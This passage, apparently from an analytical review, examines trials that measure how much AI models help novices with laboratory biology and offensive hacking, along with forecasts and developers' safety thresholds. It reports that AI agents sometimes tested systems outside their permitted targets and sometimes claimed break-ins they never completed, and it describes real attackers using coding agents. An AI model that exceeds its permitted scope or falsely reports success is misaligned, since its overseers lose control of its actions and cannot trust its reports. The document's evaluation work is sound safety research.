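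The finding that the model arm grew cells "six days sooner" reflects both more people succeeding and people succeeding earlier. Hong and colleagues averaged the number of days each person took to succeed, counting anyone who never succeeded as taking the full 53 days of follow-up. The averages were 39.3 days for controls and 33.3 days for the model arm. Among people who succeeded, those in the model arm also needed fewer attempts, typically three compared with four for controls.

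### Combining the tasks

Most tasks had too few successes to support firm conclusions individually, so Hong and colleagues also analysed all five together. This analysis allowed for differences in participants' ability and in task difficulty. It pulled the five estimated effects towards their average, moving the noisiest ones furthest.

For a typical laboratory task of this kind, the analysis estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of people can finish a task without a model, a ratio of 1.42 means about 14% can finish it with one. The estimated probability that models help at all was 85.5%.

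For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the raw ratio was 0.79. The raw ratio rests on nine successful people, while the combined analysis also uses the model arm's lead on four of the five tasks. The combined figure is probably the better guide, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and five tasks are not many from which to estimate a typical effect. (The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* describes the 1.4 as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but it refers to finishing whole tasks.)

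Hong and colleagues conclude from the upper end of the interval that the average effect was probably no higher than 2.6. That limit applies to the mix of users in the trial. If three in ten people in the model arm used the models well and the rest gained nothing, an average ratio of 1.42 would mean a ratio of 2.4 for the skilled users, and an average of 2.62 would mean 6.4. Nobody knows the true share of skilled users, so the trial does not put a firm limit on how much a practised user could have gained.

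### Getting further without finishing

The model arm led at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is less decisive than it sounds because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A group that starts ahead on a task will therefore tend to stay ahead. Some of the lead also arose because more people in the model arm started the tasks. In a better analysis, which compared how far each person got, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

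The model arm did worse than the control arm only at the end of the DNA task, which required participants to make two DNA constructs without errors. In the model arm, 22 people made at least one construct to a lower standard, and 12 of them finished the task. In the control arm, 18 people made at least one to that standard, and 14 of them finished. On the RNA task, 14 people in the model arm reached the halfway milestone and 8 finished, compared with 7 and 5 controls.

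The participants who got stuck in the middle may have run out of time. Or the models may have helped weaker participants reach a point they could not get past. In that case, a smaller share of those who reached the midpoint in the model arm would finish, even if the models hindered nobody. The published counts fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for a longer trial.

### Signs that participants used the models poorly

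The best-known sign of limited skill is that 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image. That figure is probably somewhat too high. Hong and colleagues could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all the text, so anyone who sent images only to Claude would be counted as never having uploaded one.

The wide range in total use is less informative because it includes people who left the trial early and had little chance to use the models.

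Hong and colleagues suggest that using models well may take more skill than participants already had or learned from the course. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR that many participants may be slow to learn how best to use AI. He adds that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one underestimate or overestimate the real-world effect, and that it would take more data to know whether uploading images helps.

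The course was limited because participants worked through generic exercises at their own pace, before they had seen the tasks. Someone can learn in an afternoon that models invent facts and still not know which facts about a DNA sequence to check.

Participants nevertheless got a lot of practice. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, about one every ten minutes, or roughly 850 over the 37 sessions that the average participant attended. By the end, few of them were probably still new to using AI models, though they may have kept the same bad habits throughout.

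### Signs that inexperience mattered little

Some of the trial's results count against inexperience as the main explanation. Participants who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who uploaded more images (odds ratio 0.95, 95% interval 0.59 to 1.52).

The result for earlier experience with models points in the opposite direction from the hypothesis. People with more experience did slightly better at growing cells in the control arm, but slightly worse in the model arm. For each standard deviation of extra experience, the odds ratio for having access to models was multiplied by 0.57 (95% interval 0.28 to 1.16). This could be due to chance, but the interval makes it unlikely that the benefit of access grew strongly with experience.

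This is still weak evidence about what months of deliberate practice would do. Participants rated their own experience, which for most of them probably meant everyday use. They had also all just taken the same course, which may have narrowed the differences between them. And the analysis covers only one task, growing cells, for which participants could easily get step-by-step instructions from the models. Skill might matter more on a task where the models often made mistakes.

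Between week 2 and week 8, participants in the model arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while controls became more convinced that models would have helped. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues think the model arm lost confidence because of the models' real limitations, since the two arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

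That may be right, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's programmers, for example, wrongly thought AI had sped them up. By week 8, many participants had also moved on from measuring liquids and growing cells to tasks that almost everyone failed. Confidence could have fallen because skilled users had learned where the models go wrong, or because unskilled users had given up on them.

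### Why comparisons within the model arm cannot settle the question

The researchers randomly assigned access to models, but participants decided how much to use them. Heavy and light users may therefore have differed from the start.

Suppose heavy use of the AI raises everyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Able participants succeed 70% of the time with light use and 80% with heavy use, while less able participants succeed 40% and 50% of the time. If people who struggle ask for more help, less able participants might make up four in five heavy users but only one in five light users. Heavy users would then succeed 56% of the time and light users 64%, so heavy use would look harmful even though it helped everyone.

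The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because people who make good progress have more to ask about and people who get discouraged stop asking. The lack of a correlation therefore does not show whether heavier use helps, and a positive correlation would not have shown it either.

Differences in ability were large enough to cause such problems in this trial. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully. Access to models multiplied the odds by about 1.8.

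The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes unpublished internal studies with the opposite result on usage. Novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no figures for these studies. Its finding also has the same weakness, because the participants chose how much to interact with the model.

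The analysis of earlier experience avoids part of the problem because it compares people with and without access at each level of experience. But the researchers did not assign experience, so people who had used models a lot before the trial may have differed in other ways that affected how much they gained.

### Wrong advice from the models

Many readers concluded that models could supply knowledge but not the manual skills that laboratory work requires. *From Protocol to Pipette* takes this view and compares the trial with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based questions. If so, neither better prompting nor a better model would have changed the trial's result much.

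The results for individual tasks don't fit that account well. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, and the model arm had its largest percentage-point lead on this task. Assembling DNA also involves handwork, but it begins with choosing the right fragments and materials from a list, which people can do at a desk. The models often got these choices wrong, and their users asked for the correct materials only about as often as controls did.

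In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked further into the trial's conversations. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on know-how was not the only barrier. They also report that accuracy has since improved. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right.

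The UK AI Security Institute found a similar weakness when it tested models without a human user. As of late 2025, the models could find the necessary DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to complete a whole design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

This makes it less likely that inexperience explains most of the result on the DNA task. If a model lacks the information needed to answer, a skilled user can't get the answer from it through better prompting. A skilled user could still have done better than the average participant by comparing several models, checking their suggestions with ordinary design software, or noticing that two answers contradicted each other, but how much better is unknown. Choosing materials requires no laboratory, so researchers could have given the same choice to the models alone and compared the results with what participants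 requested.

The distinction affects how to assess the risk today. If the 2025 models were the main obstacle, better models have already removed part of it, and an attacker would benefit from them without extra practice.

### What 156 hours changed

The long trial gave participants time to fail and try again. Half of those with access to the model had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, and half of the controls by day 45, so a two-week trial would have ended before half of either group had succeeded.

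Participants had to divide those hours among five tasks, however, which left an average of about 31 hours per task. The RNA task opened in session 23, so they had at most 68 hours for it, minus any time they spent on unfinished work. Participants who failed the opening exercise had to keep trying for up to ten days before they could move on.

An attacker could also spend the evenings reading and asking questions, which the trial's rules banned. This ban applied to both arms, so it surely lowered success rates in both, but it may have widened or narrowed the gap between them.

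A longer trial probably would not have shown more uplift for growing cells. If each arm had a constant daily chance of success, as in the simple time-to-success model, and 55% of controls and 69% of the model arm succeeded by day 53, then half of the controls would succeed by about day 46 and half of the model arm by about day 32. This is close to what happened. The gap between the arms would peak at around day 54, almost exactly when the trial ended. In a trial twice as long, 80% of controls and 90% of the model arm would have succeeded, and the gap would have shrunk from 14 points to 10.

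This projection is rough because it ignores the days that cells need to grow regardless of the person's skill, and it treats people who had dropped out as if they could still succeed. But it shows that the trial was already long enough for its easiest core task.

The full sequence is different, because only about 6% of participants finished it and most participants still had a long way to go. If models speed up each stage, a difference between the arms would have emerged with more time. If everyone who reached the intermediate standard on the DNA task had eventually finished it, the model arm would have ended 5 points ahead on that task instead of 3 points behind. That difference is modest, even though it is the most favourable case for the model arm among people who had got that far. If wrong advice stopped people from finishing, more time would have helped only those who found the mistake.

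In a much longer trial, a late improvement could also have come from either practice or newer models. Participants in this trial received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.

Time may matter more for hand skills than many people expect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience as protection. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the controls learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher or a model. The more that people can learn this way, the more extra time raises success in both arms, and the less of that success is due to the model.

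The trial could also have overstated what novices would achieve in eight weeks on their own. It gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result before it was known. The 77 included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and experts in biosecurity and virology.

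| Median prediction for all three core tasks | Controls | Model arm |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who have done these tasks for years forget how hard they are for beginners. But the virologists expected the smallest proportional gain. The ratio of their two medians was about 1.3, close to the trial's combined estimate, compared with 2 for the superforecasters.

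The forecasters overestimated both novices' abilities in general and how much models would help them. Their error therefore doesn't show that the trial understated uplift or that participants used the models badly. Experts in biology or forecasting had little evidence about what beginners could do in a laboratory.

After seeing the result, 65 of them answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half left their estimate unchanged, and nine raised it. Lowering the estimate is a sensible response to nine successes in 153 people, though the result could also have occurred if the models were useful and the participants used them poorly.

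They also predicted that 7% of people with access to models would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave better advice, so 7% may be too low.

### Smaller laboratory studies

Righetti says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Other hands-on studies have been much smaller or shorter.

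*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. They had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, and could try again if the first attempt failed.

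| | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If the model made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers treat the study as a test of whether such trials are practical.

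The gap halved on the second attempt, which is consistent with controls catching up when they have more time. But an expert helped anyone who got stuck, so the controls had help as well as extra time. For people using the model, that help could include advice on writing a better prompt. The pilot therefore reduced the effect of inexperience with models, which raises measured uplift, but it also gave the controls help that an isolated attacker would lack, which lowers it.

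Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift, since most people could finish it without a model. They suggested adding obstacles, including tighter time limits, that might stop controls from succeeding. A tighter limit would work only if people with a model still had enough time to finish. Otherwise, both groups would fail, creating a floor effect.

The pilot also showed that a model's interface can hinder its users. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with speech and live camera input. They found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that their equipment did not have. The switch to o1 seemed to solve these problems, but people then lost time reading its long answers. Practice might help users ask for shorter answers, but it would not have made the instruction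 about the button correct.

The UK AI Security Institute has published firmer results on writing laboratory instructions than on carrying them out. The odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI models as for people with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute doesn't report the underlying success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that odds ratio would mean that 54% of the group with models succeeded.

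This effect is much larger than the one in Cambridge, but it comes from a written task, and participants did not have to carry out what they wrote. The institute checked some AI-generated protocols in a real laboratory and found that they could work, but this does not show how many of the novices could have followed them. The institute says it hopes to release more of its results on how people use models during laboratory work.

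## Cyber trials and tools that act on their own

Hacking tasks take place entirely on computers, so researchers can give the same task to people alone, people with a model, and a model alone. Cyber trials therefore provide better evidence of how much a result depends on the user than laboratory trials do, especially now that many models run as agents that carry out the steps themselves.

### Meta's one-hour sessions

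*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early cyber trial of Meta's Llama 3 405B model. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security (attacking systems, usually to find their weaknesses) and half technical staff from other fields. Each person spent an hour on a simulated break-in with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different break-in of similar difficulty with Llama 3 in a chat window. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

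With Llama 3, the non-experts completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert completed every phase of either challenge.

Results varied so much between people that the trial could detect only large effects. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reported "insignificant uplift" for both groups, which readers can easily mistake for evidence of no effect.

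An hour left participants little time to learn how to use the model, and the model was slow. One sample reply took 37 seconds, and at that speed 30 replies would take more than 18 minutes of the hour. Some participants also hesitated to interrupt long answers because they wanted observers to see the complete output.

The model's limited ability may have mattered more than the short session. Wan and colleagues also ran Llama 3 models without a human user in 85 tests, and every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed. However, they used simple prompts and acknowledge that more work on the prompts might improve the results.

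### Practice that looks like uplift

Everyone in Meta's trial worked first without the model and then with it. Anything they learned in the first hour could help them in the second, and that improvement would look like an effect of the model. Wan and colleagues name this as a possible explanation for their results.

If an hour of practice let non-experts complete 15% more phases, whatever tools they had, the model would increase the number completed by only about 6%, since 1.15 × 1.06 is about 1.22. Time pressure could bias the result in the other direction, because some participants' second sessions ran into scheduled meetings. If that pressure cut their output by 10% and practice added nothing, the model's true benefit would be about 36%.

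Researchers can correct for practice by having half the participants use the model first. Suppose practice adds 10 percentage points to the success rate and the model adds 5. People who use the model second do 15 points better with it than without it, while people who use it first do 5 points worse with it. The average of the two differences is 5 points, the model's true effect.

The method is less accurate if people learn something from the model that helps them later, when they work without it. If using the model first adds another 4 points to later unaided scores, the people who used it first will appear to do 9 points worse with the model. The average then falls to 3 points, which understates the uplift.

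*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed one program with AI and one without, in random order. Novices gained understanding almost twice as fast with AI (0.07 points per minute, compared with 0.04 without), which brought them to about the experts' rate. AI helped the experts little.

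The study's design reduced the effect of inexperience with models. Basque and colleagues looked for people who had already used language models for reverse engineering, so even the novices had some experience with the tools. Participants could also right-click on part of a program and choose a function such as "summarise" to send the model a prompt the researchers had written. The study therefore measured uplift among people who needed little prompting skill, but the tasks involved reading code, not breaking into systems.

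### Two eight-hour trials

Few cyber uplift trials are public. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed only one trial, on biological weapons. It listed none for Meta or OpenAI, though both ran trials in 2024, so it probably left out tests of older models. In interviews that summer, Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies across all subjects. Four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish another three because of security or commercial concerns.

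The UK AI Security Institute commissioned one of the largest public trials from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave half of 157 participants access to AI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The participants included novices and people with more technical skill, and they had eight hours. Those with AI access used models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots.

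On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody in either arm completed the harder attacks, even with eight hours, so the trial had a floor effect.

The groups may have been too small for even an 18-point rise to be clearly significant. If the participants split evenly between two skill levels, each arm had about 39 novices. A trial with groups that small would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise from, for example, 20% to 38%. The difference between 18 and 5 points could also easily be due to chance.

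AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI may have given people basic skills or the motivation to continue. These early gains are weak evidence that AI would help as much with later steps.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These comparisons include only people who finished, so if AI helped some slower people finish, their times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

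Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. More practised users might have lost less time to refusals.

The *Beyond Automation* trial also lasted eight hours but gave participants an agent. Twenty people used Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their average score for security findings was 66, compared with 27 for the 20 people without AI. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 matched pairs (P < 0.001).

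| Trial | Time | AI tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 62 people | 1 hour per condition | Chatbot | Non-experts 22% more phases, experts 6% fewer, neither significant |
| Basque and colleagues, 48 people | About 70 minutes per program | Built-in functions and chat | Novices almost twice as fast, experts little changed |
| Aguirre and colleagues, 157 people | 8 hours | Chatbots | Novices +18 points and technical participants +5 on the easiest attack |
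| *Beyond Automation*, 40 people | 8 hours | Agent | Average score 66 with AI, 27 without |

Eight hours was therefore long enough to show a large effect in one trial but not in the other. The agent is one possible reason. Scoring is another, because *Beyond Automation* gave points for each finding and all 40 participants found at least one, so nobody scored zero.

### Why agents need less from the user

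A chatbot's user has to decide what to ask, run the suggested commands and tell the chatbot what happened. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied this process among 41 participants at a 24-hour university hacking contest in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. Participants had a chat assistant with a choice of Claude models and a two-minute training video.

Participants usually ran the assistant's commands without checking them. They rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions, and the median time between a suggestion and their report of the result was 23 seconds. In these exchanges, they were mostly copying text between the model and the computer. An agent can do that itself and write its own instructions for the next step.

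Skill with AI seemed to matter a lot when people used the chat assistant. Participants with more AI experience succeeded on about 62% of the tasks they brought to it, compared with about 27% for those with less. People with little AI experience were just over half of the group but received 91% of the refusals. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly submitted a whole challenge, hoping for a better answer, and this worked even less often than novices' other attempts.

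This evidence doesn't fully separate skill with AI from skill at hacking. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, and skilled hackers will have solved more of them.

The researchers also gave the contest's 17 challenges to agents running the same Claude models. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, in about four hours and for about $95. It had up to three attempts at each challenge. A better model can't explain the agent's lead over most participants, because they could use the same models.

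Agents should therefore reduce dilution. In the earlier example, only three in ten people used the model well, so the measured gain was 9 points instead of 30. If an agent let nine in ten people get the full benefit, the measured gain would be 27 points, even if the participants were just as inexperienced.

The standalone model score is also a better guide to what a beginner can achieve when the tool acts on its own. The biology novices who scored below their models had to find and pass on each answer themselves. Someone who gives an agent a goal and leaves it to work should do about as well as the agent does in a test with similar instructions.

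That score still depends on the software around the model. With the same strong model, agents that could install new tools and run commands directly did much better than agents with a restricted set of tools. With a weak model, the best agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100. Whoever builds the agent therefore now does much of the elicitation that the user used to do, and a researcher who tests a model in a poor agent will underestimate what a beginner could do with a better agent.

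### Repeating the RAND challenges with agents

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the RAND trial's challenges to Claude Code with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, using simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People using 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours.

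The researchers changed both the model and the way of using it, so their retest can't show how much each contributed. They also wrote the prompts themselves and stepped in when a process hung. In one case, a model built on progress another model had already made on the target system. A trial in which novices install and run the agent would be a stronger test.

Even so, the retest suggests that longer sessions with the old chatbots would have been a poor way to estimate the current risk. When RAND published the trial in May 2026, agents that could solve all its challenges were already publicly available. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that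 rate, task length would have grown between three and four times from the start of the trial to its publication.

Results from a larger contest also suggest that agents help weaker competitors most. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of 120 teams with agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But teams chose whether to enter with an agent, and those that did may have been more serious competitors.

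### Offenders with little skill

Some low-skilled people have used agents to carry out real attacks. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes one case, in which security researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server the attacker had used. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and the agents worked out the rest.

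This case shows that someone can succeed with poor prompts, but not how often. Researchers are much less likely to learn of people who tried the same thing and failed. Without a control arm, they also can't tell what this attacker could have done with older hacking tools.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They scored each account's risk from the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation.

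That weak link fits the idea that agents make skill less important, but it could also result from how the sample was selected. The sample includes only users whom Anthropic detected and whose activity it had enough detail about, so it leaves out skilled attackers who avoided detection and beginners who gave up early. The score also measures how concerning an account's activity was, not whether its attacks succeeded.

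Guru and colleagues argue that the most dangerous users stand out by how they connect a model to other software so that it can carry out many stages of an attack. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in a 2025 espionage campaign by a group that had built such a system. Agents may therefore be important even though users with only a chat window had about the same risk scores as those with coding agents.

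People may be able to use that kind of system without the skill needed to build one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), anyone can now download free software that provides much of the same setup. The report describes individuals running campaigns against many victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical.

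### What still depends on the user

In the cases Anthropic described, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Choosing a worthwhile goal takes some knowledge of what is valuable and what is within reach. Hacking contests don't test this, because the organisers set the goal and tell competitors when they have reached it.

*Beyond Automation* is a better test of judgement, because participants had to decide where to look and when to stop. Working alone, the agent scored 76, above the average for people using it. But it never reached the target's internal network. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent did, as did 3 of the 20 without AI.

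The agent kept working on a system that led no further. Another agent stalled on the same system but got through after its participant sent it to a different one. A second participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to keep looking and it eventually reached the internal network. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

However, the researchers ran the agent alone only once, and seven of the 20 people with the agent also failed to reach the internal network. Even if the agent alone were as likely to succeed as the people using it, a single run would fail 35% of the time. The examples of people redirecting the agent are stronger evidence that judgement helped than the comparison with that one run.

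Users also need to notice when an agent wrongly reports success. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings from people with the agent and about a fifth of those from people without AI. Some reports described a break-in that the agent had never completed. Hack The Box, which ran the contest with 120 agent teams, warns that beginners may lack the knowledge to check an AI's output. The company sells security training, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the rejected findings support the warning.

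Agents can also do things their users did not intend. In *Beyond Automation*, 15 of the 20 people with the agent tested systems outside the permitted targets at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. This extra activity could increase a real attacker's chance of being detected. According to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, the person who breached 14 companies made a different mistake by revealing their identity and location in their own logs.

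These skills may matter more against organisations that actively defend themselves. The systems in RAND's challenges did not respond when attacked, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter attacks. An agent that solves every passive challenge might still need a skilled user when a defender changes the system during the attack.

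## What AI developers concluded from their own trials

AI developers test new models before releasing them and publish the results in reports called system cards. Anthropic has published more human trials of biological misuse than its competitors, so its system cards are the fullest record of how a company uses trial results to make safety decisions.

Anthropic sets a cut-off in advance for most tests. It explains in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, that a result below the cut-off helps rule out a dangerous ability, while a result above it means only that the test can no longer rule it out. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer then weigh all the evidence and decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

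Anthropic has two thresholds for biological weapons. The lower one covers help for people with basic technical backgrounds. The higher one covered help for state weapons programmes until February 2026, when the company redefined it to cover help for skilled teams creating new kinds of weapon.

### A precaution below the cut-off

In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that one group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic hired eight to ten people for each group through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

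*Claude 4*, an online summary of the system card, gives average scores of 63% with Opus 4 and 25% without it, each plus or minus 13 points, for a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the most uplift it would accept, but judged 2.53 "sufficiently close" to that limit and released the model with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous information.

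Anthropic called this a precaution. It could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 could give beginners dangerous help, but it had not concluded that the model could. It also had evidence from outside the trial. According to the card, as quoted in The Stack's news article *Claude 4*, expert testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process, although the model also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

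The trial was too small to show whether the true ratio was above or below the limit. If the 13 points are the standard deviation among participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If the 13 points are a standard error or the half-width of a confidence interval, the interval for the ratio is wider.

Anthropic noted that a written trial leaves out the persistence of real attackers, among other things, but did not adjust the result for it. Treating 2.53 as too close to 2.8 still left, in effect, a safety margin of about 10%. Whether that is enough to cover inexperience or a two-day limit depends partly on who took part and how well they used Claude. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites this trial as valuable evidence that is worth less if outsiders can't examine its methods.

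Anthropic had little laboratory evidence to compare with the written plans. In 2024 it ran a hands-on pilot with eight people and found no uplift. But all the participants did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, with or without Claude, so Claude had little room to improve their results.

### Experts and a harder task

For the higher threshold, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level expertise the harder task of writing a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders scored each protocol and counted up to 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol unworkable.

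| Model | Days allowed | Average score with the model | Ratio to controls | Average critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not given | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | Chart only | Not given | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | Chart only | Not given | 4.3 |

The last two rows come from the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic adds that participants in the three most recent trials had 16 hours of working time, spread over the days allowed. Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than users of the older Opus 4.5. This may be because they had one day less to finish, but with ten people in each of these groups, the difference could also be chance.

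Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two thresholds for an important signal: a score more than twice the controls', or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average. The model met neither, though it came very close to the first.

The longer time limit made the first cut-off, double the controls' score, harder to reach. Dividing the score of each group that had a model by its ratio gives a control average of about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial, so reaching the cut-off would have taken about 0.55 in the earlier trial and 0.68 in the later one. The gain from having a model grew by almost half between the trials, from 0.22 to 0.33, but the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97. If an even longer trial had raised the control average to 0.5, no model could have passed the cut-off, because the maximum score is 1.

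Anthropic mentioned the difference in time only to explain why it compared each model with its own control group, and did not consider whether four days might be too short. It called its cut-offs highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and because writing a protocol may not predict success in carrying it out. Both are reasons to think the trial exaggerates the danger. In its account of the trial, Anthropic did not discuss how skilled participants were with Claude, which could have made the trial understate the danger.

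Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the higher threshold, and kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It admitted that the case for ruling the threshold out was "less clear" than it would have liked. It attributed much of its doubt to how little it knew about state weapons programmes, not to the trial.

### A stricter cut-off for Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic lowered the cut-off from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8 and stopped using the ratio. People using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the Opus 4.5 standard but was well above the new cut-off.

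There is a case for the stricter standard, since a protocol with four critical failures would not work, and Anthropic pointed out that the task concerned a virus whose reconstruction scientists had already published. But changing a cut-off between trials makes it harder to tell whether a verdict reflects the model or the standard. The stricter cut-off also left no realistic chance that more practice would change the outcome. The best of the 12 people using Mythos Preview had two critical failures, so the average would have missed the cut-off even if everyone had matched that person.

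Anthropic also changed how it used the trial. For Opus 4.5, the trial had informed the decision about the higher threshold, but Anthropic now treated it as evidence about known weapons, which fall under the lower threshold. The result did little to settle whether the model had crossed that lower threshold. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident, and applied strong filters anyway.

The average scores appear only in the card's chart, and accounts of the chart differ. One gives 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the controls, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card, gives 0.27 for the controls, which would make the ratio about 2.4. The old cut-off of 2 falls between these ratios. With only six controls, the ratio would be imprecise even if the accounts agreed.

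To check whether participants in this trial had used the model poorly, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, with more tools and no human participant. The agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for people using the model. These biologists, unlike the novices in the Scale AI study, apparently did about as well with the model as it did alone. A practised biologist working with an agent might still do better than either, by catching mistakes that the agent missed.

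For the higher threshold, Anthropic relied on experts' ratings and a second exercise, in which ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help. Graders did not judge any plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no control group for this exercise, so "uplifted" here means graders thought the model had helped.

Several of the experts who rated the model found that it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one warned that the experts might be worse at spotting its errors in those areas.

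### Skill as a reason for reassurance

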